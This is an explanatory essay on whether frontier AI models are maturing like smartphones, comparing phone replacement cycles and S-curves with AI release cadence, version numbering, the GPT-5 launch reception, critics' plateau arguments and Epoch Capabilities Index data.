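# Are AI Models Maturing Like Smartphones? Whether Frontier Progress Is Slowing into Incremental Releases

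## How smartphones matured and how AI models are released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both from November 2026. Companies now replace these models every few months, often raising the version number by only 0.1. Many people now see a new model as they see a new phone, as slightly better than the last and soon forgotten. The comparison implies that AI models have become a mature product and that the large improvements are over. Judging it requires knowing how phones matured and what a new version of a model is.

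### The smartphone record

Phones with email and web browsers existed before 2007, but most had small keyboards or a stylus. Apple's first iPhone, on sale from June 2007, had a touchscreen across most of its front and could display ordinary web pages. Large additions followed almost every year: an app store in 2008, video recording in 2009, a much sharper screen and a front camera in 2010, and a fingerprint reader in 2013. After that, most yearly changes improved existing features, such as cameras, screens, batteries and processors. Face recognition, 5G and folding screens were new, but few of them let people do something they couldn't do on a two-year-old phone.

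The replacement cycle, the average time a user keeps a product before moving to a newer one, followed a similar course. *How Often Do People Upgrade Their Phone?*, from the phone trade-in site SellCell, puts the worldwide cycle at 2.9 years in 2009. It shortened to 2.4 years by 2013, while the yearly gains were still large, and stayed there until 2015. It then lengthened to a peak of 3.7 years in 2022, and the estimate for 2025 is 3.5. The industry tracker Counterpoint Research reports almost the same level, with 43.4 months (3.6 years) in 2023 and 43.0 months in 2024, and forecasts 40.4 months by 2029. The worldwide cycle has therefore stopped lengthening, at least for now, but in the United States the average age of phones at trade-in or upgrade rose from 3.16 years in 2020 to 3.84 in the first three quarters of 2025, according to figures SellCell cites from the insurer Assurant.

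People are keeping their phones longer only partly because new models are less novel. The average US upgrade cycle went from 25 months in late 2016 to 32 months in late 2017, according to NPD figures in BizTechReports' *Strategy Analytics*, and phones can hardly have lost that much novelty in one year. People used to time their upgrades to two-year contracts with mobile carriers, but that habit was fading. Kang (2024), in *Smartphone Replacement Cycle Forecast, 2016*, also blames the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and energy prices, along with users who were content because new devices were "not drastically different". David Kerr of the research firm Strategy Analytics, quoted in Apple World Today, pointed to "consumer perception of diminishing innovation" and to flagship prices of $1,000 and more. In survey results that SellCell collected, people cited battery performance (75%) and screen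 damage (55%) as reasons for replacing a phone more often than wanting to keep up to date (38%).

Unit sales peaked at a little under 1.5 billion phones in 2016. The research firm Omdia expects 1.093 billion in 2026, 152 million fewer than in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Smartphone prices to hit record high as volumes fall 12% in 2026* (2026). IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) forecasts a steeper fall of 16.7%, a record, to just over 1 billion, with the average price up 27.6% to $581. A shortage of memory chips is causing this year's drop, so the drop is weak evidence of maturity, although it lengthens the replacement cycle further. *Smartphone sales drop as chip costs soar* (Gonzalez, 2026) cites an analyst who sees consumers keeping their devices longer and turning to refurbished ones.

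Chien (2026) found in *Global smartphone shipments fall 14% as brands launch more 5G models* that smartphone shipments fell by an estimated 14% in the first three quarters of 2026, while the number of new 5G models rose by 18.4%. This is relevant to AI because it shows that makers can launch more products in a year when buyers want fewer of them.

### Signs of maturity and the S-curve

Four signs of a mature product can be checked against evidence:

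- The gain from one year to the next gets smaller.
- Rival products do much the same things.
- Users wait longer before they upgrade.
- Makers compete on price and finish more than on new functions.

Phones show all four. Upgrading is the best documented, while the evidence for similarity is only indirect. Eight makers each had more than 200 million phones in active use in 2025, according to the Counterpoint data in TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*. This suggests that none of them sells something the others cannot match.

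Maturation of this kind often follows an S-curve: growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as one method nears its limit. The usual formula is the logistic equation,

dp/dt = k · p · (1 − p/L),

where p is performance, L is the limit of the method and k is the growth rate at the start. While p is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and performance grows by nearly the same percentage each year. The yearly gain is largest when p reaches half of L. Beyond that point each year adds less than the one before.

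The formula is hard to use for early forecasts because nobody can estimate L from the first years of growth. Methods with low and high limits produce almost the same data on the lower part of the curve. Each curve also describes only one method. Keypad phones, for example, had little room left to improve by 2006, and anyone who extended the keypad curve would have predicted stagnation a year before the iPhone started a new curve.

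### How a company makes and numbers a model

Training a language model starts with pretraining, the broadest stage. The model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of text and other data. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer more likely. Developers then train the model further, including through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software adjusts it towards attempts that score well, such as code that passes its tests.

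Reinforcement learning became much more prominent on 12 September 2024, when, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company released o1-preview and o1-mini, models "trained with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning tasks". They were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A company can repeat the later stages without repeating pretraining, which is one reason new versions can follow each other so closely. Outsiders rarely learn which releases share a pretrained model, but the end dates of their training data can give a hint. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which came out in April, May and June. The shared date shows that three releases in eight weeks did not need three new collections of data. It does not prove that the models share a pretrained base,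 since a company can pretrain several models on the same data.

Companies also sell each generation in several tiers. Larger models tend to be more capable and cost more to run, so a customer who sorts millions of emails wants a different one from a customer with a hard programming problem. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four, with prices per million tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word):

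| Model | Intended use | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | demanding reasoning, long tasks | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | long coding and office work | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | balance of speed and intelligence | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | simple tasks in high volume | from $0.10 | from $0.50 |

A fifth name, Claude Mythos, refers to a restricted version of the Fable model with some safeguards lifted. In this line-up, a model numbered 5.2 ranks above one numbered 5.5.

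The digit after the decimal point marks a point release, such as GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four weeks apart in late 2025. No standard sets how much better a model must be to get a new digit, and companies choose the numbers partly for marketing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, seven weeks after GPT-4.5, and announced the same day that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. Tiers can also change rank. "Sol" was the top tier of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, but by September it ranked below a new tier, "Astra".

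The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can be used to compare these steps. It combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models, into a single scale on which GPT-5 is fixed at 150. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1, GPT-5.3 Codex 156.2, GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, so successive increases of 0.1 in the version number came with gains of about 1, 2 and 3 points. The exact gains are uncertain because the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models overlap and Codex is the only coding version in the group. Still, nothing in the scores suggests that an increase of 0.1 represents a fixed gain in capability.

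Some model updates don't get a new version number. In February 2026, OpenAI changed the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant's responses without renaming the model (OpenAI, 2026). A week earlier, it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for developers without changing the weights, so people may well have noticed an improvement in an unchanged model.

Other releases get a new number mainly because they are cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5, and is as good for most tasks as Claude Fable 5.1, released three weeks earlier. A release like this barely advances the frontier, but it makes near-frontier ability affordable for more users.

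### How often new models come out

GPT-3 appeared in the middle of 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly three years later. Estimates of the pace since then depend on who is counting. The best-known count covers OpenAI and Anthropic and comes from an animated chart that spread on X in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the chart shows a new model every 73 days in 2023, which would mean five releases that year, and every 18 days in 2026. The article's own tally for 2026 is 14 flagship models in 265 days, or one every 19 days. Neither count comes with a definition of a major model.

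OpenAI's log, the copy of its release notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) and the table of Claude models at endoflife.date contain most of the dates for a recount. Here a major model is a general-purpose text model with a new name or version number. The count excludes the smallest tiers, specialised models (for coding, security, biology, images or speech) and versions that differ only in using more computation on each answer. Models that one company launches on the same day count as one, as do a preview and its finished version. A narrower count includes only models that were their company's strongest on general sale at release, and deciding which ones qualify takes some judgement.

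| Period | Major models | Average interval | Company's strongest only | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 61 days | 6 | 61 days |
| 2024 | 4 | 92 days | 4 | 92 days |
| 2025 | 11 | 33 days | 10 | 37 days |
| 2026, to 24 November | 19 | 17 days | 11 | 30 days |

The wider count for 2026 agrees with the chart, but the narrower one does not. In the narrower count, the interval between new top models has halved since 2023, whereas in the chart it has fallen to a quarter. Most of the difference in 2026 comes from the middle tiers, which now get their own launch days. There were so few early releases that counting one more can change the figures substantially. For example, Anthropic revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 without changing its version number, and including that revision would cut the 2024 interval from 92 days to 73.

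Both counts also combine two companies' releases. Separately, OpenAI released a new strongest model about every 66 days in 2026, and Anthropic about every 55. Both still release far more often than Apple and Samsung, which put out new phones once or twice a year, according to a June 2025 CNN article on the same contrast.

Releases appear to have sped up even more in counts that cover more companies, partly because the number of companies releasing models has grown. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. The gap fell proportionally less within single companies, from 116 days in 2024 to 29 at Anthropic and from 103 to 35 at OpenAI. Segreto attributes part of the speedup to a one-time change, in which developers stopped saving improvements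 for a yearly flagship and began shipping them as point releases.

Not every company follows the trend either. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tried to exclude minor point releases and found in June 2026 that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up, at six and five major releases a year respectively. Google's pace had been flat until a burst of releases that spring, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025.

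### Three questions inside the comparison

People who say that AI models have become like phones may mean that each release is a small step, that capability is growing slowly, or that users hardly notice the difference. All three became true of phones at about the same time, so there was little need to distinguish them, but with AI models some can be true while others are not.

Annual growth equals the average gain per release times the number of releases that year, so many small steps can add up to more than one large one. On Epoch AI's index, the record rose from 155.1 to 162.5 between December 2025 and June 2026 in four steps, the largest of which was 3.2 points. A long gap between releases does not guarantee a large gain. Claude 3 Opus came almost a year after GPT-4 and scored 0.3 points higher.

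Whether users notice progress depends on what they ask for. Someone who wants a recipe or a polite email may have found a two-year-old model good enough, and will see no change in a successor that can repair a large program unaided. Presentation matters too, as the cool reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 showed. Two months before that launch, Leo Gebbie, an analyst at CCS Insight, told CNN that advances were becoming "more incremental and harder to label" for customers. These are separate claims, because an advance can be hard to explain to customers even when it is large.

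AI models also don't have a replacement cycle like phones do. Phone owners decide when to upgrade, but chatbot users often get a new model because the company has removed the old one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, less than six months after its release.

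## The case that AI models have become a mature product

Most of the well-known arguments that AI models have matured date from August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models that many ChatGPT users preferred. Many people had expected a step change, a gain that lets a model do something its predecessors could not do at all or not reliably enough to be useful. To them, GPT-5 looked like an incremental release, somewhat better at what its predecessor already did.

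### The launch of GPT-5

GPT-3 and GPT-4 had set the standard. Within days of GPT-4's release in March 2023, hundreds of experts were alarmed enough to call for a pause of at least six months in building anything stronger, according to CTech's *AI plateau?* (2025). Many people expected GPT-5 about a year later. OpenAI instead released models under other names, including GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, as Krietzberg recounted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*.

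OpenAI encouraged high hopes for GPT-5. Before the launch on 7 August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*. At the event he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". He also called GPT-5 "a significant step along our path to AGI", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but OpenAI uses the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

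GPT-5 scored well, but it led rival companies' models by small margins or not at all. The figures below come from *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a newsletter article by the education company DeepLearning.AI; TechTalks' *OpenAI’s GPT-5*; and the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an article by the AI researcher Michael Rovatsos.

| Test | Content | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 74.9% | Claude Opus 4.1: 74.5% |
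| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard questions from many fields | 42% | Grok 4: 44% |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 94.6% | OpenAI's o3: 88.9% |
| OpenAI's internal test | research and engineering problems that had held up the company | 2% | OpenAI's o3: 2% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 earlier in the same week as GPT-5. GPT-5 trailed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. But it ranked first in every category on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, and its gains were large compared with GPT-4, though not with that summer's rivals.

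The product caused at least as much anger as the scores. ChatGPT now had a router, a program that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each question, and it malfunctioned on launch day. Even when it worked, people could not easily tell which model was answering. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, complained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 users sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. On the ranking site Artificial Analysis, GPT-5 ranked first when set to reason at length but below the older GPT-4.1 when set to reason as little as possible. Users soon posted examples of the model's embarrassing mistakes, such as counting three b's in "blueberry". On the betting site Polymarket, the implied chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour.

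OpenAI had also removed older models from the menu. Thousands of people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, and within a week the company restored it for paying subscribers. CIO Dive reported that Altman acknowledged the bumpy rollout. The petition is weak evidence about GPT-5's abilities, since much of the complaint was about its manner. One Reddit user quoted by CTech called its writing "so sterile" and compared using it to asking a mathematics professor to be Emily Dickinson.

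### The argument for a plateau

The AI researcher Yannic Kilcher called this the "Samsung Galaxy era of LLMs" (large language models), in which each new model brings the equivalent of a slightly better camera or a faster processor. His video is listed on frontpage, a site that mirrors the discussion forum Hacker News, as "The era of boundary-breaking advancements is over?" *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, quotes an early reviewer's remark that GPT-5 "was hard to complain about". Newport thought people say this kind of thing about an iPhone 16, "not a generation-defining technology".

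Other critics reached similar verdicts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5*, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" and "just the latest incremental advance". David Bader, who directs a data science institute in New Jersey, told Krietzberg that "the improvements are slowing down". John Licato of the University of South Florida thought the model should have been called GPT-4.2. None of them dismissed it entirely. Marcus found it "not a terrible model", and Licato said it was disappointing only relative to what people expect from a big version number.

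Put together, their reasons form an argument in five steps:

1. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were large advances because OpenAI scaled up pretraining, with bigger models and more text.
2. After GPT-4, further scaling of this kind brought smaller gains.
3. From late 2024, companies therefore turned to post-training, the stages after pretraining, which improves a model mainly at particular tasks.
4. All the companies face the same limit, so their models end up much alike.
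5. Companies with similar models compete on price, speed and features.

The first three steps come from Newport, who compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He wrote in the *New Yorker* that "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari", in a passage Marcus quoted in *OpenAI's Waterloo?*. Marcus gave a reason for the fourth step, arguing that language models fail on problems that differ too much from their training data. Because every company builds on the same kind of model, he argued, dozens of attempts at a "GPT-5 level" system have stopped at about the same place. Rovatsos saw the router as a further sign, since a company that puts its effort into choosing between models may have run out of ways to improve them.

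This argument is more than a complaint about one launch because it includes a cause. On this view, pretraining had neared the limit of its S-curve, and post-training only refined the result. The opposing view is that reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, started a new curve with its own room for growth. Both sides can accept everything that happened up to GPT-4, so they mostly disagree about step 3.

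### Whether post-training only tunes a model

The account of the early leaps is broadly right. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4, so outsiders have to infer how much of the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from scale. The claim of smaller returns also had support at the time. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024), for example, summarised late-2024 reports of disappointing results and scarce training text.

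The claim that post-training makes only narrow improvements is weaker. It fitted the evidence of mid-2025 fairly well, because reasoning models had gained most in mathematics and programming, and GPT-5 did no better than o3 on OpenAI's own research problems. Newport treated programming as one useful application among several, but it is an odd example of a narrow skill, because a model that can write and run programs can also analyse data, operate other software and automate much office work.

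Programmers' opinions also changed quickly. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, "slop". Two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin. One programmer's change of mind doesn't measure how much the models improved, and Wiblin found the wider evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looks, with models still struggling on complex real-world tasks. Still, small refinements to mature products don't easily explain such a reversal.

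Marcus had cited GPT-5's poor result on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence of the generalisation problem. The next test in that series, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games without instructions, so memorised answers are of little help. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, according to Xia Qi's column *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Companies can train models on similar games, but a perfect score would still be very unlikely if models had a fixed inability to handle new problems.

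The same column has an example that supports Marcus's view. The developer Theo Browne asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rewrite a compiler (a program that translates code) in another programming language. The model worked alone for seven days, mostly on making the code smaller, and left the compiler 56% slower. Browne then told it to focus on speed, and after four more days it had not changed the core logic. In 2025 Marcus described the field as making "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". Failures like this one still lend some support to a version of that criticism, although an eleven-day programming project is a much harder test than counting letters in "blueberry".

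### What convergence between rivals can show

By August 2025 no company had a clear lead. OpenAI was struggling to remain "the undisputed pacesetter" (Fortune, 2025), and Marcus predicted that GPT-5 was unlikely to stay ahead for "more than a couple months". He was nearly right, as Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late November. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Altman responded by declaring a "code red" inside OpenAI. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which it said beat all existing models by a substantial margin.

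The models did converge, and the lead now changes hands often. But companies can stay close together whether they are all improving quickly or slowly. If the best models of three companies score 50, 51 and 52 in one year and 80, 81 and 82 in the next, the gaps are just as narrow, though every company has made a large advance. Phones became similar at about the time their yearly gains shrank, which makes it easy to take similarity as a sign of slowing progress.

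A shared limit is also only one possible reason the companies are so close together. Marcus himself noted that many of OpenAI's best people had left, some of them to start competitors. Noah Faro, technical head of the AI finance startup Farsight, says that news of the slightest development spreads through the industry very quickly. Job moves and leaked ideas would keep companies close together even if the technology had plenty of room to improve. Under a shared limit, the whole group should stop improving, while fast imitation would let it keep improving together. The group has kept improving, and by June 2026 the record on Epoch AI's index was 12.5 points above GPT-5's score.

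Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have also moved closer to the leading models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that the best open-weight model averaged 47.5% of the leader's score in the first thirteen weeks of the data and 70.9% in the last thirteen. The gap was smallest in the week of 25 May 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 80.4%. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the following month, so the leading models were still improving as the open-weight models gained on them.

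### Competition on price

GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and undercut Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. TechTalks wrote that the hype had hidden how much the low price mattered, and Marcus wrote that OpenAI was "being forced to cut prices".

The best models have since become more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, four to six times as much as GPT-5 did, even though OpenAI priced it 20% below its predecessor. Token prices are an imperfect comparison, because a newer model may need fewer tokens for the same task and Astra belongs to a higher tier. Xia's column on 钛媒体 puts Astra's cost at $2.89 per task, 5% of the figure for Claude Fable 5.2, and describes the launch as an attempt to undercut Anthropic, which fits the claim that rivals compete on price. Higher token prices are also compatible with the comparison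 to phones, because flagship phones became more expensive as their market matured.

Customers choosing cheaper models are better evidence of maturity. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of model costs. The margin turned positive again after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026) reports that customers' spending on Anthropic's flagship was levelling off in August because cheaper models did the work well enough. The title overstates this, since spending was levelling off rather than falling, but a growing number of jobs evidently don't need the strongest model. Phones reached that stage too, but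 the fact that an older AI model can already do a task doesn't show whether the newest one can do more.

Some buyers also upgrade quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data on the AI traffic handled by Vercel, a company that hosts software for developers. The half-life of a model there is six weeks, and most of the traffic goes to models less than two months old. The worldwide replacement cycle for phones is about three and a half years. Developers can often switch models by changing a line of code, so they may do it for a small gain or a lower price. The fast switching therefore suggests that customers still care about new models, but it can't show that each one is much better.

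### Model fatigue and release inflation

By the autumn of 2026, the complaint had shifted from one disappointing model to the number of models being released. In the first week of September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google followed on Wednesday with Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. CNBC reported that week on "model fatigue" among business customers, and 凤凰网's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) retold the report in Chinese. Executives and IT managers were spending a lot of time and money comparing products' prices and abilities. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the cloud company Runpod, said the fatigue was real and blamed an overheated market in which companies constantly have to draw attention to themselves. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, thought model developers were competing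 for a share of customers' budgets and wanted to show that they innovate at least as fast as their rivals.

Most of this fatigue is about the cost of choosing a model. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the startup Clockwork Systems, said that if his company wanted to evaluate ten models for a task, it might test only five because the tests use expensive computing power. Yet he thought every release was now so strong that people could hardly tell what counts as a leap. His fatigue plainly comes from the possibility that each model is worth switching to, rather than from too little difference between them.

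Faro described most of that week's launches as point releases but made an exception for GPT-6 Astra, and named Fable 5 and Kimi K3 as the two recent models that had changed the industry. According to *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026), GPT-6 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for its cybersecurity abilities.

Fatigue has also been a poor predictor of a slowdown. Lazzaro (2024) made much the same complaint about the number of releases on 26 September 2024, two weeks after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models.

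Xia's November column added the term "release inflation" (发布膨胀) to describe companies releasing more and more models while each release means less. Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon since late September, and people joked online that it wanted to complete the periodic table. Launches had also become interchangeable. Companies demonstrate slides, spreadsheets, code, video and agents, then announce that the model is stronger, reasons more efficiently and costs a certain percentage less per token. Xia thought ordinary users noticed the improvements less and less.

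Xia's column attributes this to financial pressure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and promoted its low cost per task. In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion, but its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Xia concludes that companies now release models partly to reassure investors. The timing fits, but Xia offers little other evidence of this motive, and a company can time a launch for investors whether the model is a small improvement or a large one. OpenAI's finances also don't look much like those of a mature business, since its revenue grew by almost half in a single quarter.

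### The forecasts of 2025

Some of the critics' 2025 claims were predictions about later models. Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find 2025 models "a lot more useful to them than 2024 models", despite their higher benchmark scores. If benchmark gains had stopped helping businesses, companies should have been just as indifferent to later models. In April 2026, Leigh-Ann Russell, chief information officer of the Bank of New York, told Fortune (2026) that the bank was seeing "a step change" in accuracy with GPT-5.5. The bank is only one customer, with early access, and it is a friendly one: OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) had already named it among the company's business users. Vercel's data cover far more decisions and suggest that developers find newer models worth the switch.

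Marcus's most general forecast is hard to score. Shortly before GPT-5 launched, Marcus predicted that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and models of the world. Almost all of that essay was copied from one from December 2022, with "GPT-4" changed to "GPT-5". The earlier version came just before GPT-4, which critics now cite as the last great leap. Because the forecast fits both launches equally well, it can't be used to distinguish a slowdown from rapid progress. Marcus may still be right about what AGI requires, since in the essay on OpenAI's "Waterloo", Marcus placed AGI "maybe in the next decade" and claimed only that language models would not "lead the way" to it.

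A narrower claim, that scaling alone would not be enough, has held up better. Much of the improvement since late 2024 depended on what companies added to pretraining. This supports Marcus on the limits of scaling but weakens the inference that progress was ending.

Newport had asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". If that meant the models available in August 2025, better ones arrived within months. By June 2026 Newport was criticising the companies for something else, demanding in the podcast episode *Dear AI Companies* that they stop "doom trolling", a term for their public warnings about the dangers of their own products.

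## The case that frequent releases hide fast progress

The critics of 2025 judged progress by how much each model improved on the last. That depends partly on how often companies release models. When the same yearly gain is spread over more releases, the average improvement is smaller and launches look less impressive.

This argument accepts that new models often seem like small improvements but denies that this shows progress is slowing, because frequent releases also make each step small. Nobody can tell from a single launch whether a small step comes from slow progress or frequent releases. Telling them apart requires measuring G across many releases, on a scale that still works at the end of the period. Single benchmarks rarely last that long because leading models soon score too high for the test to distinguish between them, a problem called saturation. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)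 avoids this by combining many benchmarks.

### How the index measures ability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Each model gets one number, its ability, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve links them:

score(m, b) = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the ability of model m, while D and α are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallower curve, which can separate models over a wider range.

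The curve also shows why raw scores can mislead. Suppose each of four successive models has more ability than the one before, by an amount that adds 2 to the value inside σ. Their scores might be 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The last improvement in ability is as large as the others, but it raises the score by only 10 percentage points.

Researchers can observe only the scores, so they use software to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match them. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Most missing scores do little harm if enough models share benchmarks. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C on another, the method can compare A with C through B. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it has no built-in assumption that newer models are better.

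The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by that constant. Epoch AI sets the zero point and unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so 20 points is the distance between the leading model of June 2024 and the leading model of August 2025.

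### Seven records in ten months

GPT-5 set a record on the index in August 2025, and by June 2026 seven later models had each set a new one. The scores and 90% intervals below come from the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026.

| Record-setting model | Release date | Score | 90% interval | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | none (fixed) | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 0.29 |
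| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 0.77 |

The seven steps average 1.8 points each, but they add up to 12.5 points in 306 days, or about 14.9 a year. If companies had made the same progress with one release a year, each release would have gained about 15 points, more than 60% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

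A calculation like this can exaggerate progress if it starts from an unusually weak model, but GPT-5 was not unusually weak. Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting models since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year and gives an expected score of 150.07 on GPT-5's release date.

The gain from a single release is hard to measure. The intervals of GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 overlap almost entirely, and their scores differ by about an eighth of the width of either interval. The intervals of all the other neighbouring pairs in the table overlap too. The total gain over ten months is much larger than the error. Because GPT-5's score is fixed, Fable 5's interval puts the gap between the two models at 9.3 to 15.8 points. Gains can also be clear within a few months, as the interval for December's GPT-5.2 Pro lies entirely below that for April's GPT-5.5 Pro.

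Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have switched order between versions of the index. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. The data behind a study in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in early July had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.29 to 161.00, and in September Fable 5 was ahead again. The models had not changed, but the index is refitted when new test results are added, which moves old scores slightly. All three versions put both models at least ten points above GPT-5.

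Overlapping intervals make neighbouring models look harder to tell apart than they are, because an error in a shared benchmark moves both scores in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method for the index that allows direct comparisons between two models and gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4 against their predecessors

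Critics of GPT-5 often contrasted it with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The index has no scores for models from before 2023, so it can't be used to check this comparison. The comparison can be checked with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs.

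Epoch AI used METR's estimates to compare GPT-4 and GPT-5 with their predecessors. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second gain was smaller, but it took 29 months instead of 34. The time horizon therefore grew at nearly the same pace, doubling about every 6.6 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

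Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports how long a person would take to do the programming tasks each model could manage: nine seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Users who were amazed when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had seen roughly an eightfold gain, about a third of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

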